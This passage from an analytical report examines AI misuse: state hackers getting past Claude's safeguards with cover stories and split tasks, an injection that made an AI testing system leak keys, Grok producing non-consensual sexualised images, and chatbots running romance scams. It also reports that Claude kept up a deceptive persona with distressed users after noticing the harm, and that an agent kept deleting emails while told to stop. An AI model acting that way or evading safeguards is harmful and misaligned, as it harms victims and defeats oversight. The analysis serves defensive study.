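OpenAI asked whether its models had given attackers anything they couldn't have got from public sources. GTG-1002 arguably got nothing of that kind from Anthropic's model, since Anthropic says the group's custom work went into connecting existing tools, with little technical innovation. The two companies therefore disagreed less than their headlines suggest, because OpenAI was asking whether the methods were new, while Anthropic was impressed by how much a few people could do with them.

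OpenAI's later reports don't show whether it still holds this view, because they don't cover hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and influence operations. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers fake journalists and a think tank that spread political messages for Russian and Iranian operations.

Other companies have since reported cases that go further. Google's statement in February was close to OpenAI's, but three months later it reported the criminal zero-day. Anthropic's September cases include the undergraduates' search for unknown flaws, and the attackers in those cases weren't using its most powerful models. "Old methods, faster" is probably still a fair description of most skilled groups, but it doesn't fit a group that can suddenly find flaws it couldn't have found before. Speed can also make a defense useless,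 even when each step of an attack is an old one. If GTG-20006 can change its malware before security companies send out an update to catch it, the update won't work.

### Judging a defence by its strongest attacker

The engineers' rule goes back at least to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. A designer who assumes a weaker enemy may find out too late that the assumption was wrong. Another reason to follow the rule with language models is that beginners can copy an expert's jailbreak.

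Giovanni Apruzzese and his co-authors raised a well-known objection in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), a paper on attacks against machine-learning systems. A gradient measures how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, and researchers use it to work out which changes will fool the model. The paper argues that real attackers mostly use simple tricks instead, so the people who run these systems have had little reason to adopt the defences that researchers propose. It calls for threat models that account for the resources an attack requires.

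The espionage cases support this view. GTG-1002 was a well-funded state operation that got past Claude's safeguards by splitting up the work and pretending to be a security company. Google saw Chinese groups try similar stories on Gemini. These methods required no mathematics, so a provider that had prepared only for jailbreaks that are computed mathematically would have been unprepared for them. It would still have needed skilled testers who were persistent and good at deception.

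One reply is that AI is making sophisticated methods easier to use. Attackers prefer simple tricks because they take less effort and usually work, so their preferences may change as the difference in effort shrinks. Searching security devices for unknown flaws used to require scarce experts, but GTG-10007 had agents doing it around the clock. Another group in Anthropic's September report, a Russian-speaking criminal operation labelled GTG-50020, planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, causing it to reveal its access keys. The group repeated similar attacks on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Skilled attackers are also presumably better at avoiding detection, so the record probably undercounts them.

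The evidence supports only half of this reply. The best examples are of attackers using AI to break into other people's systems. To get past the safeguards on the model itself, the known state groups still mostly rely on cover stories, perhaps because cover stories still work. If providers get better at seeing through them, skilled attackers will have more reason to try cleverer methods, and AI could help them do it.

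Another objection is that the strongest attackers can use other systems. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a sensible Chinese state group would have built its own system instead of using Claude, where an American company could watch it. She wondered whether GTG-1002 wanted to be seen. OpenAI has a clearer example. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on its own machines, so the refusal probably did little to hinder it.

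An influence campaign mostly needs fluent text, which many models can write. Hackers seem to care more about having the best model. GTG-50020's stated goal was to get into an unreleased version of Claude, and it tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. It probably would not have tried so hard if a free model had been as good. Requiring safeguards to withstand the strongest attackers therefore makes most sense for abilities that only the leading models have. Where a freely available model would do nearly as well, a skilled group that meets a refusal can switch to that model.

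## The view that most harm comes from easy, everyday misuse

Some people think the argument about beginners and experts overlooks most of the victims, because the most common harms require neither expertise nor a jailbreak. The product may do whatever the user asks because its maker set few limits, or the request may look innocent enough to get past the limits it has. For example, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents won't stop a fraudster from getting a love letter translated into Indonesian.

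This view had some support before 2026. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Nahema Marchal and other researchers at Google, covers about 200 incidents reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. It divides misuse into two main types. In one, people use a model's ordinary abilities to do harm, for example by faking someone's voice or face, inventing evidence or producing posts in bulk. In the other, they attack the model itself, for example by jailbreaking it. Most of the incidents involved ordinary abilities and needed little technical expertise. The usual aims were to sway opinion, make money or defraud someone.

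Journalists tend to report harms that are new and easy to see, so the collection can't show how common each harm was. It also ends before X added Grok to its public conversations, which led to the largest known case of everyday misuse.

### How the Grok episode began

In December 2025, xAI let everyone on X edit images with its chatbot, Grok. A user could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and type an instruction, and the altered picture would appear publicly in the same thread. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples of what people typed.

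Elon Musk, who owned both companies, helped turn this into a craze. On 31 December he posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Between then and 8 January, Grok produced more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

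Three groups counted the sexual images and got different answers, partly because they used different definitions. Conger and colleagues ran AI models over 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of what Grok posted, or 1.8 million images, showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and judged 65% of them sexualised, which implies about three million. The center included men and children, and counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. About four-fifths of those people appeared to be women.

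None of the three could establish how many of the people shown had consented. Musk's picture of himself, for example, would presumably have counted as sexualised under the nonprofit's definition. But even if only a tenth of the images in the lowest estimate showed people who hadn't consented, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

The victims included actresses, musicians and influencers, but also people who seemed to be ordinary users of X. One woman replied to a picture of herself and told Grok to delete it immediately because she had never given permission.

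The number of images showing children is less certain. The nonprofit found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from this that there were more than 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, and age is hard to judge from a picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. That probably goes too far, since the nonprofit's definition included swimwear and the law in many countries is narrower.

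Child-protection bodies report smaller but more reliable numbers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and gets them taken down, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts assess the material themselves, so there is little doubt about what the videos show. The real total is presumably higher, because the analysts can count only what they find.

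### What the company and the regulators did

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that a post from Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" at the start of January. On 8 January, X limited image-making through that account to paying subscribers, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, X said it would stop anyone using the account to put real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

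Several countries banned Grok, but investigations have been slow. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened one on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October and had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but had not issued even a provisional finding. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom also can't investigate the images people make in the separate Grok service, because British law doesn't cover them.

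The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Large platforms in the EU have to assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three reports. She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

In November the states of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", meant to attract users to a product behind its rivals. The company that now runs Grok replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that these people should be prosecuted.

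The company describes attackers who got around its protections, while Virginia describes a product that gave people what they asked for. Virginia's description fits the first week of January better, since an instruction like "put her in a bikini" doesn't bypass any protections. The company's fits the following months somewhat better, because by then users had restrictions to get past.

### What was left after the restrictions

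In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) study roughly 50,000 conversations on X that contained a Grok image they could still retrieve. These came from about two million conversations that their team at Delft University of Technology collected by repeatedly sampling Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March 2026. The team used ten accounts of its own because X had refused its official request for data.

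An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations, and a researcher looked at each one. In 1,526 of them, or about 3% of all the conversations, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made it. In 57 of those cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so there may have been consent.

January's figures of 41 to 65% aren't comparable with the Delft team's much lower one. The January counts included any picture with enough bare skin, whatever the user had typed, while the Delft team counted only clear requests that Grok had fulfilled. The team has no data from before the restrictions, so it can't tell whether the share of abusive images went up or down. The total number of images fell, so the number of victims probably did too.

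The requests that worked were often for small edits to someone's clothing, pose or surroundings. Many would have been harmless with a different photo, or if the user had stopped after the first request. A filter that searches for explicit words would miss many of them, so Fontana and colleagues want X to check the whole conversation, including the original picture, before Grok posts anything.

About 81% of the people in the images appeared to be women. The researchers' model classed 23% as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model got people's public roles right only about half the time.

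The 1,526 cases that remained came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. There is no similar breakdown for January, when the craze presumably drew in far more people who tried it once or twice. If so, the restrictions mostly deterred casual users, and the people who stayed were more determined.

### Scams built from harmless requests

Grok's maker could have recognised many of the abusive requests from the words and the picture. Fraud is harder to recognise, because a scammer mostly asks a model for the same things an honest business does.

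OpenAI reported in February 2026 on a fake dating agency, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. It advertised on social media to people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, a "mentor" pressed them to pay for increasingly expensive tasks, leading up to a final and largest payment that the scammers called the "kill".

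They asked ChatGPT for advertising copy, a logo, a picture of a receptionist and help with their website. They also had it translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A real dating agency with foreign owners might ask for all of these things.

Another operation, also probably in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover the money for a fee. The operators most often asked the model for translations, sometimes telling it to reply in American English or to sound like a lawyer. According to the FBI, the scam particularly targeted the elderly.

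Both groups also made requests that should have raised suspicion. The dating scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that estimated the "kill" for each victim. Some users said they worked in scams, in one case when asking for tax advice. The fake lawyers had it make a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. A model could have refused to make the card without knowing anything else about the user. But refusing wouldn't have stopped the translations, which the scammers needed much more.

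Anthropic found a much larger operation, run by an app studio in China. The studio had used Claude to build more than twenty dating apps and then to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio claimed that everyone on the apps was human. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media to reassure anyone who had doubts.

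Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and many such apps are legitimate. A single conversation didn't show that the user was paying for it or believed the other person was real. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including in some where users had said they were seriously ill or in acute distress.

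The view needs amending for fraud. These operators were opportunistic criminals whose requests to the model were easy, so none of them needed much evasion skill, but they had a good deal of skill at fraud itself. The Cambodian dating scam had separate departments for finding victims, receiving them and supervising staff. The Chinese studio designed its apps to behave differently while Apple and Google were reviewing them.

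A lot of the harm also depends on companies that don't make the models. OpenAI thinks targeted adverts were a key reason the dating scam reached its victims. On 3 December 2026 the EU accused Facebook's owner, Meta, of failing to protect people from such adverts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of scam adverts that people in the EU had seen billions of times. Some used AI to impersonate public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. The Commission doesn't say what proportion did, so its figures show the scale of online fraud but not how much of it depends on AI.

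### What people who jailbreak models want

If the most common harms don't require a jailbreak, many people who write jailbreaks may have motives other than causing harm. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, which first appeared in 2023, Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who try to make language models misbehave. Most did it out of curiosity and for fun. Some also worried about the harm models could do and wanted to expose weaknesses. The researchers define the activity as a non-malicious search for a model's limits.

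Malicious people are less likely to agree to an interview, so the study shows that playful motives are common but does not establish how common they are. It also covers an early period, when making a model misbehave was easier.

Another motive is sex. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined logs from a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations with researchers. Sexual role-play was the second most common use, after creative writing. These users may not be typical, but the finding suggests why an ordinary user might want to get past a filter.

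A provider that measures misuse by counting jailbreaks would miss the harm done when someone asked Grok to undress a colleague in a photo, because that took no jailbreak. It would still count a jailbreak used to get an erotic story about invented characters, which breaks the provider's rules but probably hurts nobody unless someone with worse intentions copies the jailbreak.

### Whether these harms are small

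Victims of image abuse describe serious harm, which counts against the objection that fake bikini pictures and romance scams are unpleasant but minor. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Clare McGlynn and others, who interviewed 75 people about sexual images that someone had made or shared without consent. The effects went well beyond the first distress and included isolation and broken relationships. The study dates from 2021 and covers real photographs as well as fakes, so it may overstate the harm from a typical Grok picture, though it is probably a fair guide to the harm from the worst ones.

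Victims also struggle to get the images removed. In another study that the Delft team cites, researchers reported intimate images to X. It quickly removed the images they reported as breaches of copyright, but within three weeks it had removed none of those they reported as non-consensual nudity.

The losses from the scams are harder to establish. Messages the scammers typed into ChatGPT suggest that the dating operation took thousands of dollars a day and the fake lawyers took thousands from individual victims. OpenAI couldn't confirm either figure, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses. Even so, a loss of that size could ruin someone who had already been defrauded once. Whether many such losses should count for more than a small chance of a catastrophe is a separate question.

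### Whether they would have happened anyway

A stronger objection is that people made fake sexual images and ran romance scams long before they had chatbots, so even if there are many victims, the models may have added little to what attackers could already do.

Before Grok, someone who wanted a fake nude of a real person usually had to find a specialised website or app, often paid, and upload a photo. The service produced the image in private, and the user then had to post it somewhere. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok combined these steps in a single public reply. The photo had often already been posted on X, where other users could see the reply.

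Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. On the lowest estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours. A fake pornographic video is usually much worse than a picture of someone in a bikini, so these figures don't show which did more harm. The number of images that older services made in private is also unknown. But most people who joined the Grok craze probably wouldn't have paid a specialist website to undress a stranger and then posted the result under their own account.

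The objection is much more convincing for determined users. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X goes far beyond Grok, and quotes a post that invited readers to see a neighbour without clothes. An EU ban on AI systems that make such images came into force on 2 December 2026. Companies may now offer an AI system in the EU only if it has adequate safeguards against making them (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The next day, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban, but a study of three forums where people make these images found that a new American law hadn't reduced activity on them.

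In the scams, the models mostly replaced workers. If one person can send 500 messages a day, the Chinese studio would have needed more than 300 people to write what Claude wrote. Criminal groups in Cambodia run scams with large staffs, so the studio could perhaps have hired that many, but it would have had to pay them and keep them from talking. Claude probably let the studio reach far more people for the same money. The fake law firms depended less on ChatGPT than the studio did on Claude, since they mainly used it for translation and could have switched to any free translation service.

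## The view that skill no longer identifies dangerous users

Scammers and Grok users did harm with requests that took no technical skill. A newer view holds that even in hacking, a person's skill is now a poor guide to how dangerous they are, because a model can do the difficult parts for anyone. On this view, a provider should look instead at what an account gets the model to do, especially how much of an attack it leaves to the model.

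The main evidence is Guru, Moix and Klein's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), an Anthropic study of 832 banned accounts that covers March 2025 to March 2026. They conclude that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". They have statistics for the claim that skill is a poor guide to risk, but they rely mostly on a single case for the claim that orchestration is a good one.

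### How Anthropic sorted the accounts' actions

The study uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods run by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) describes it as based on real-world observations. A "tactic" in the catalogue is a goal an attacker has at some stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data. A "technique" is a way of achieving that goal, such as sending a fraudulent email. Each technique has its own number, so two companies investigating the same intruder can tell whether they saw the same technique.

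Anthropic summarized what each account had done, picked out the techniques and matched them to the catalogue. If someone asked Claude to write a password-stealing program, disguise it from antivirus software and list the users on a network, that would count as at least three observations. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK that Anthropic used.

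That works out to about 17 observations per account. The median account used 16 distinct techniques, so the count apparently records whether an account used a technique, not how often. Someone who broke into one company would get the same count as someone who broke into fifty companies in the same way.

### Why the risk score adds its parts

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

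- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the person's harmful intent is, how skilled they seem, how they try to avoid detection, and what other intelligence Anthropic has. Claude grades the skill from the account's prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could help with the harm, and how risky the interface is. Claude Code and the API, which connects other software directly to the model, get the most points because they can automate actions.
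- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack with a missing ingredient fails. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts most deserve attention, and a zero can be misleading for that purpose. The table below compares two invented accounts. The last column is the product of the parts, each taken as a fraction of its maximum, scaled so that the highest possible score is 100.

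| | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes working malware, no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Makes a clumsy break-in at a small firm | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6 |

Anthropic adds the scores together, which puts the malware writer at the top of the list, where an investigator might stop him before anyone is hurt. Multiplying the scores would keep him at the bottom until someone was.

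The drawback, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the total measures concern rather than damage. An account whose owner announced plans to cause serious harm but made no progress could score 50, the same as an account whose owner stole from a hospital without announcing it.

### What the banned accounts did

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware, and almost 65% used it to disguise code or files. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

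Those 54 accounts averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. No other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. The link is plausible, since someone who needs help with lateral movement has usually broken in already. It may also be partly circular, because an investigator who scores likely consequences will give more points to an intruder who is already inside.

Skill was a much weaker marker of risk than security teams might expect. Guru and colleagues separated the points for skill from the rest of the score and compared the two. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures followed bell curves, an account in the more skilled half of the sample would have about a 59% chance of being in the riskier half, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. So skill still gave some indication of risk, but a provider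 that relied on it would often be wrong.

The number of techniques was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Beginners evidently ask for nearly as wide a range of help as experts, although this doesn't show that they could use the help.

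Guru and colleagues also point out that removing skill from the score hardly changes the ranking. The top six accounts stay in the same order, and the old and new rankings have a correlation of 0.96. But skill is one of four factors that share the 35 points for threat, so it is worth about 9 points out of 100 if the four are weighted equally. Removing such a small part from almost any total would leave the order much the same.

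The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second half.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual review of security incidents by the American telecoms company, analysed 793 of Anthropic's banned actors and found that less than 1%, or at most seven people, were in the high or critical risk categories. Nearly all of the rise therefore came from a shift between low and medium, and Guru and colleagues may be describing only a handful of accounts when they discuss the habits of the "highest-risk" actors.

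### The case for orchestration

GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025, received the maximum score of 100. Yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues therefore looked for the difference in how the group combined its techniques.

Most of the banned users had Claude write tools for them, whereas GTG-1002's framework let Claude use the tools itself and decide what to try next. Claude adapted when it came across systems that nobody had planned for. It gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records for theft, though a person directed the final download.

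Anthropic calls this kind of framework the "more durable differentiator" and expects it to matter for longer than lateral movement, because it determines how many stages of an attack can run in sequence without a person. Lateral movement still distinguishes high-risk accounts, but it may soon be ordinary because more and more people are asking for help with work inside a network.

The 13,873 observations can't test this idea because ATT&CK had no entry for orchestration when Anthropic did the study. The study also doesn't show how many of the 832 accounts ran their own agent framework, or the average score of those that did. The nearest substitute is the choice of interface. About 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, which can carry out many steps by itself, and those who used only Claude Code were no riskier than those who used only the chatbot.

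GTG-1002 scored 100, which requires full marks for every part, including orchestration and presumably skill. Its case therefore can't show which of the two made the group dangerous.

The criminals who typed "fetch crypto" into Cairn left almost everything to AI agents, and about 90% of their attempts failed. But in several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic described in September 2026, a person directed every step. Orchestration therefore seems to predict how many victims one person can attack better than it predicts how badly each victim suffers.

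The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced new ATT&CK techniques for attacks that use AI, which may soon allow other researchers to count such attacks. It also announced an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

### How selection can shrink a correlation

Anthropic banned more than these 832 accounts during the year, but included only those it knew enough about to map their techniques. Selecting accounts this way can make skill look less important than it is, even if nobody has made a mistake.

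Imagine that 1,000 people misuse a model, and that we somehow know which of them are skilled and which deserve serious concern:

| | Low concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Unskilled** | 700 | 50 |
| **Skilled** | 50 | 200 |

Skill predicts high concern very well here, with a correlation of 0.73. Of the skilled people, 80% are of high concern, compared with about 7% of the unskilled.

The 700 people in the first box are the easiest to overlook because they ask for a little help, don't get far and leave little to write up. Suppose the company's study includes only 70 of them, along with everyone from the other three boxes. Then 42% of the unskilled people in the sample are of high concern, and the correlation falls to 0.38, even though nobody's behavior has changed.

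Some of the most capable attackers may be missing too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that they may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If 150 of the 200 skilled, high-concern people also drop out of the invented sample, the correlation falls to 0.08.

I have no business treating these invented numbers as an estimate, of course.

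The true correlation could be close to 0.28, and a different kind of selection could have raised the measured one, for example if investigators had left out accounts that didn't fit a familiar type. But nobody can apply 0.28 to attackers in general without knowing who was missing from the sample.

The way Anthropic measures skill could lower the correlation further. An expert may type lazy prompts, and a beginner may paste in instructions from a forum, so Claude will sometimes misjudge their skill. Random errors like these pull a correlation towards zero. The points for clear intent may have a similar effect, because a skilled attacker with a good cover story would lose some of them.

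The claim that skill "no longer" identifies dangerous users also requires a comparison with the past. The study gives one correlation for the whole year and none for the time before attackers had capable models. Skill may have become a worse guide, but the study can't show that it has.

### What else could explain the rise

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the jump from 33.5% to 56.1%. Anthropic may have got better at finding the more serious accounts, which would change the sample. Having more detectors may also have raised the scores of accounts that behaved similarly, since Verizon lists the number of times an account set off Anthropic's detectors among the signals used in the rating.

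Claude also improved during the year. Part of the score depends on how much the model could help with the requested harm, so the same request might earn more points in February 2026 than in April 2025. The danger could therefore have grown even if the users had not changed.

Users' requests changed much less than the scores did. Requests for help with finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and with automated data theft by 6.2%, while those for developing capabilities fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16. These changes point towards more work inside victims' networks, as Anthropic says, but they look too small to explain the whole rise in scores.

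Some of the increase may be due to where the line between low and medium falls. If the two halves of the year had similar numbers of accounts, somewhat under half of all accounts were above the line for the year, so it must be near the middle of the range of scores. Many accounts were probably close to the line, and a rise of a few points could have moved a lot of them above it.

Attackers probably became more dangerous over this period, given what Google and Anthropic reported later in 2026. But the share of accounts above the line doesn't measure how much more dangerous they became.

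### Whether orchestration is itself a skill

Jacob Klein, one of the study's three authors, had said earlier that building the framework was the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation. Zhang's taxonomy includes the ability to build software around a model as a skill. If that is right, GTG-1002 was dangerous partly because its members had a new kind of skill, which a threat model that dropped skill altogether would leave out.

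Free frameworks weaken this objection, because someone who downloads ARTEX doesn't have to build anything. Guru and colleagues expect traditional ways of judging attackers to fail once people with little skill can "build, command, and operate expert-level harnesses", meaning frameworks like ARTEX. But if everyone can run one, running one will no longer distinguish dangerous users, just as Anthropic expects lateral movement to stop distinguishing them.

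A more modest version of the view avoids this problem. A provider can't see a user's qualifications, but it can see a model breaking into one network after another with nobody checking its work. That deserves a quick response whatever the user's skill, though skill would still affect what happens next, as the espionage cases suggest.

Autonomy doesn't prove bad intent, though. Honest security testers use the same frameworks, and GTG-1002 pretended to be a security company, so a provider also needs evidence about whether the person has permission.

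### What outsiders can check

Anthropic sells Claude, decided which accounts to ban, chose the sample, designed the score and used Claude to grade users' skill. It has reasons to present misuse as serious but under control, although a company concerned only with its image might not have disclosed that 560 of its users had sought help with malware.

Anthropic published an interactive chart of the techniques, with the accounts anonymized. Outsiders can study how often each technique appears, but they can't read the original prompts, grade the skill again or look at the accounts Anthropic left out. A useful next step would be for independent experts to grade a random sample of banned accounts without seeing Claude's grades.

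Other companies can't easily collect the same evidence. Attackers mostly use AI on their own machines, where victims can't see it, as Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, written for the security firm Vectra AI.

Verizon did the most useful outside work, though it had to rely on Anthropic's sorting of the accounts' actions. It checked how many known hacking programs already used each technique that the banned actors had asked about. The median technique was used by 55 programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were used by one or none. So a beginner with 16 techniques is less alarming than it sounds, because tools for most of them already existed. Claude probably added speed and help in putting the techniques to use.

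Verizon also has records of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, which come closer to measuring damage than Anthropic's score does. Phishing made up 44% of the network-entry techniques that the banned actors sought help with, yet its share of actual break-ins has barely changed in recent years. AI may be helping people write better phishing emails without making many more of them work, at least against organisations. Verizon doesn't cover fraud against individuals.

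Attacks on software flaws better support the worrying view. They made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for breaking in, and Mishcon de Reya notes that their share of breaches rose from 20% to 31% in a year. AI is only one possible cause, since the typical organisation also had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before. Verizon's breach records end in October 2025, so they cover little of the half-year in which Anthropic's scores rose.

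## What incident records and company reports can count

The four views disagree partly about how many people of each kind misuse models. The case for building defences around ordinary users and small-time fraudsters is stronger if they make up nearly everyone who misuses models. Knowing the size of each group would help, though a small group can still do more harm than a large one.

Two kinds of public record might provide an answer: incident databases and the companies' threat-intelligence reports. Nobody designed either kind to count attackers.

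### A database made from news stories

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People submit news stories, editors review them, and stories about the same event form a single record. By the end of July 2026, the records were numbered up to 1,618. Globaia, which keeps its own smaller list, cites a Stanford count of fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

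Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 records that the database added between May and July. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group, with 27. Another 25 concerned political influence, and 12 concerned sexual images. The rest included 19 about unreliable documents, such as court filings with invented citations, and 18 about robotaxis and other machines. Only 11 concerned AI agents or cybersecurity, and some were accidents. In one accident, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails while the director was telling it to stop.

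Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating these groups as a measure of how often each harm happens. Fourteen of the 25 influence records come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He had noticed reports of fake videos around its election, so he searched the local press more closely and then went back through older stories. If he had searched Albania's press instead, the database would presumably contain a cluster of Albanian cases.

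Each record also counts once, regardless of how much harm it describes. In one of the new records, scammers used an AI-made picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. Another concerns a platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds.

Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that the number of incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. Atherton told Booth that part of the rise reflects greater press interest in AI.

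### How much of it is malicious

The database doesn't sort its records in a way that makes trends easy to see. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify each record by the type of risk, how severe the harm was, and whether someone caused it on purpose. An earlier version of the tracker put 35% of all incidents, and 57% of 2025 incidents, under "malicious actors". Of the 426 malicious cases, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The other 97 included cyberattacks and influence operations.

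In the current version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, malicious actors are still the largest category, and the vast majority of it is still fraud and manipulation. About half of all incidents are classed as intentional, which is more than the malicious share in the earlier version, presumably because a company can do something harmful on purpose without being an attacker, for example by secretly scoring job applicants with software.

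The tracker uses the same records as the AI Incident Database, so its figures are less independent than they look. They include the same cluster from Kosovo and are skewed in the same ways by what people chose to submit. The model agrees with a panel of experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, but it can't add facts that the journalist didn't have.

The malicious share of reported incidents could have risen from 35% to 57% because there were more malicious cases, or because journalists had lost interest in chatbots that say something offensive. Booth's figures point to a real increase in reports of malicious use, which rose eightfold from 2022. They don't show how much of that increase came from more misuse and how much from more reporters looking for it.

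### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It had about 19,349 entries in late November 2026, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had in July.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automated process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm from AI, and a larger one checks the rest. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. Another model summarizes the event from three articles and looks for earlier entries about it. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate entry, so a story that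 stays in the news for weeks may be counted several times.

The total also includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. Of twenty entries dated 24 November 2026, nine were about people using AI to deceive, attack or steal. Ten were about harm that might happen in future, including a Greek company's plan for a defence subsidiary, a protest in London, and a ban on chatbot toys in New York. The remaining entry was about a lawsuit over smart glasses. Twenty entries from one day are too few to estimate a share for the whole monitor, but they show that 19,349 is not a count of attacks.

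Some of the labels are wrong. According to one of the twenty entries, AI-assisted attacks had hit more than 43 organisations in South Korea that year, twice as many as the year before. Yet the event is classified as a hazard, on the grounds that no actual harm has occurred.

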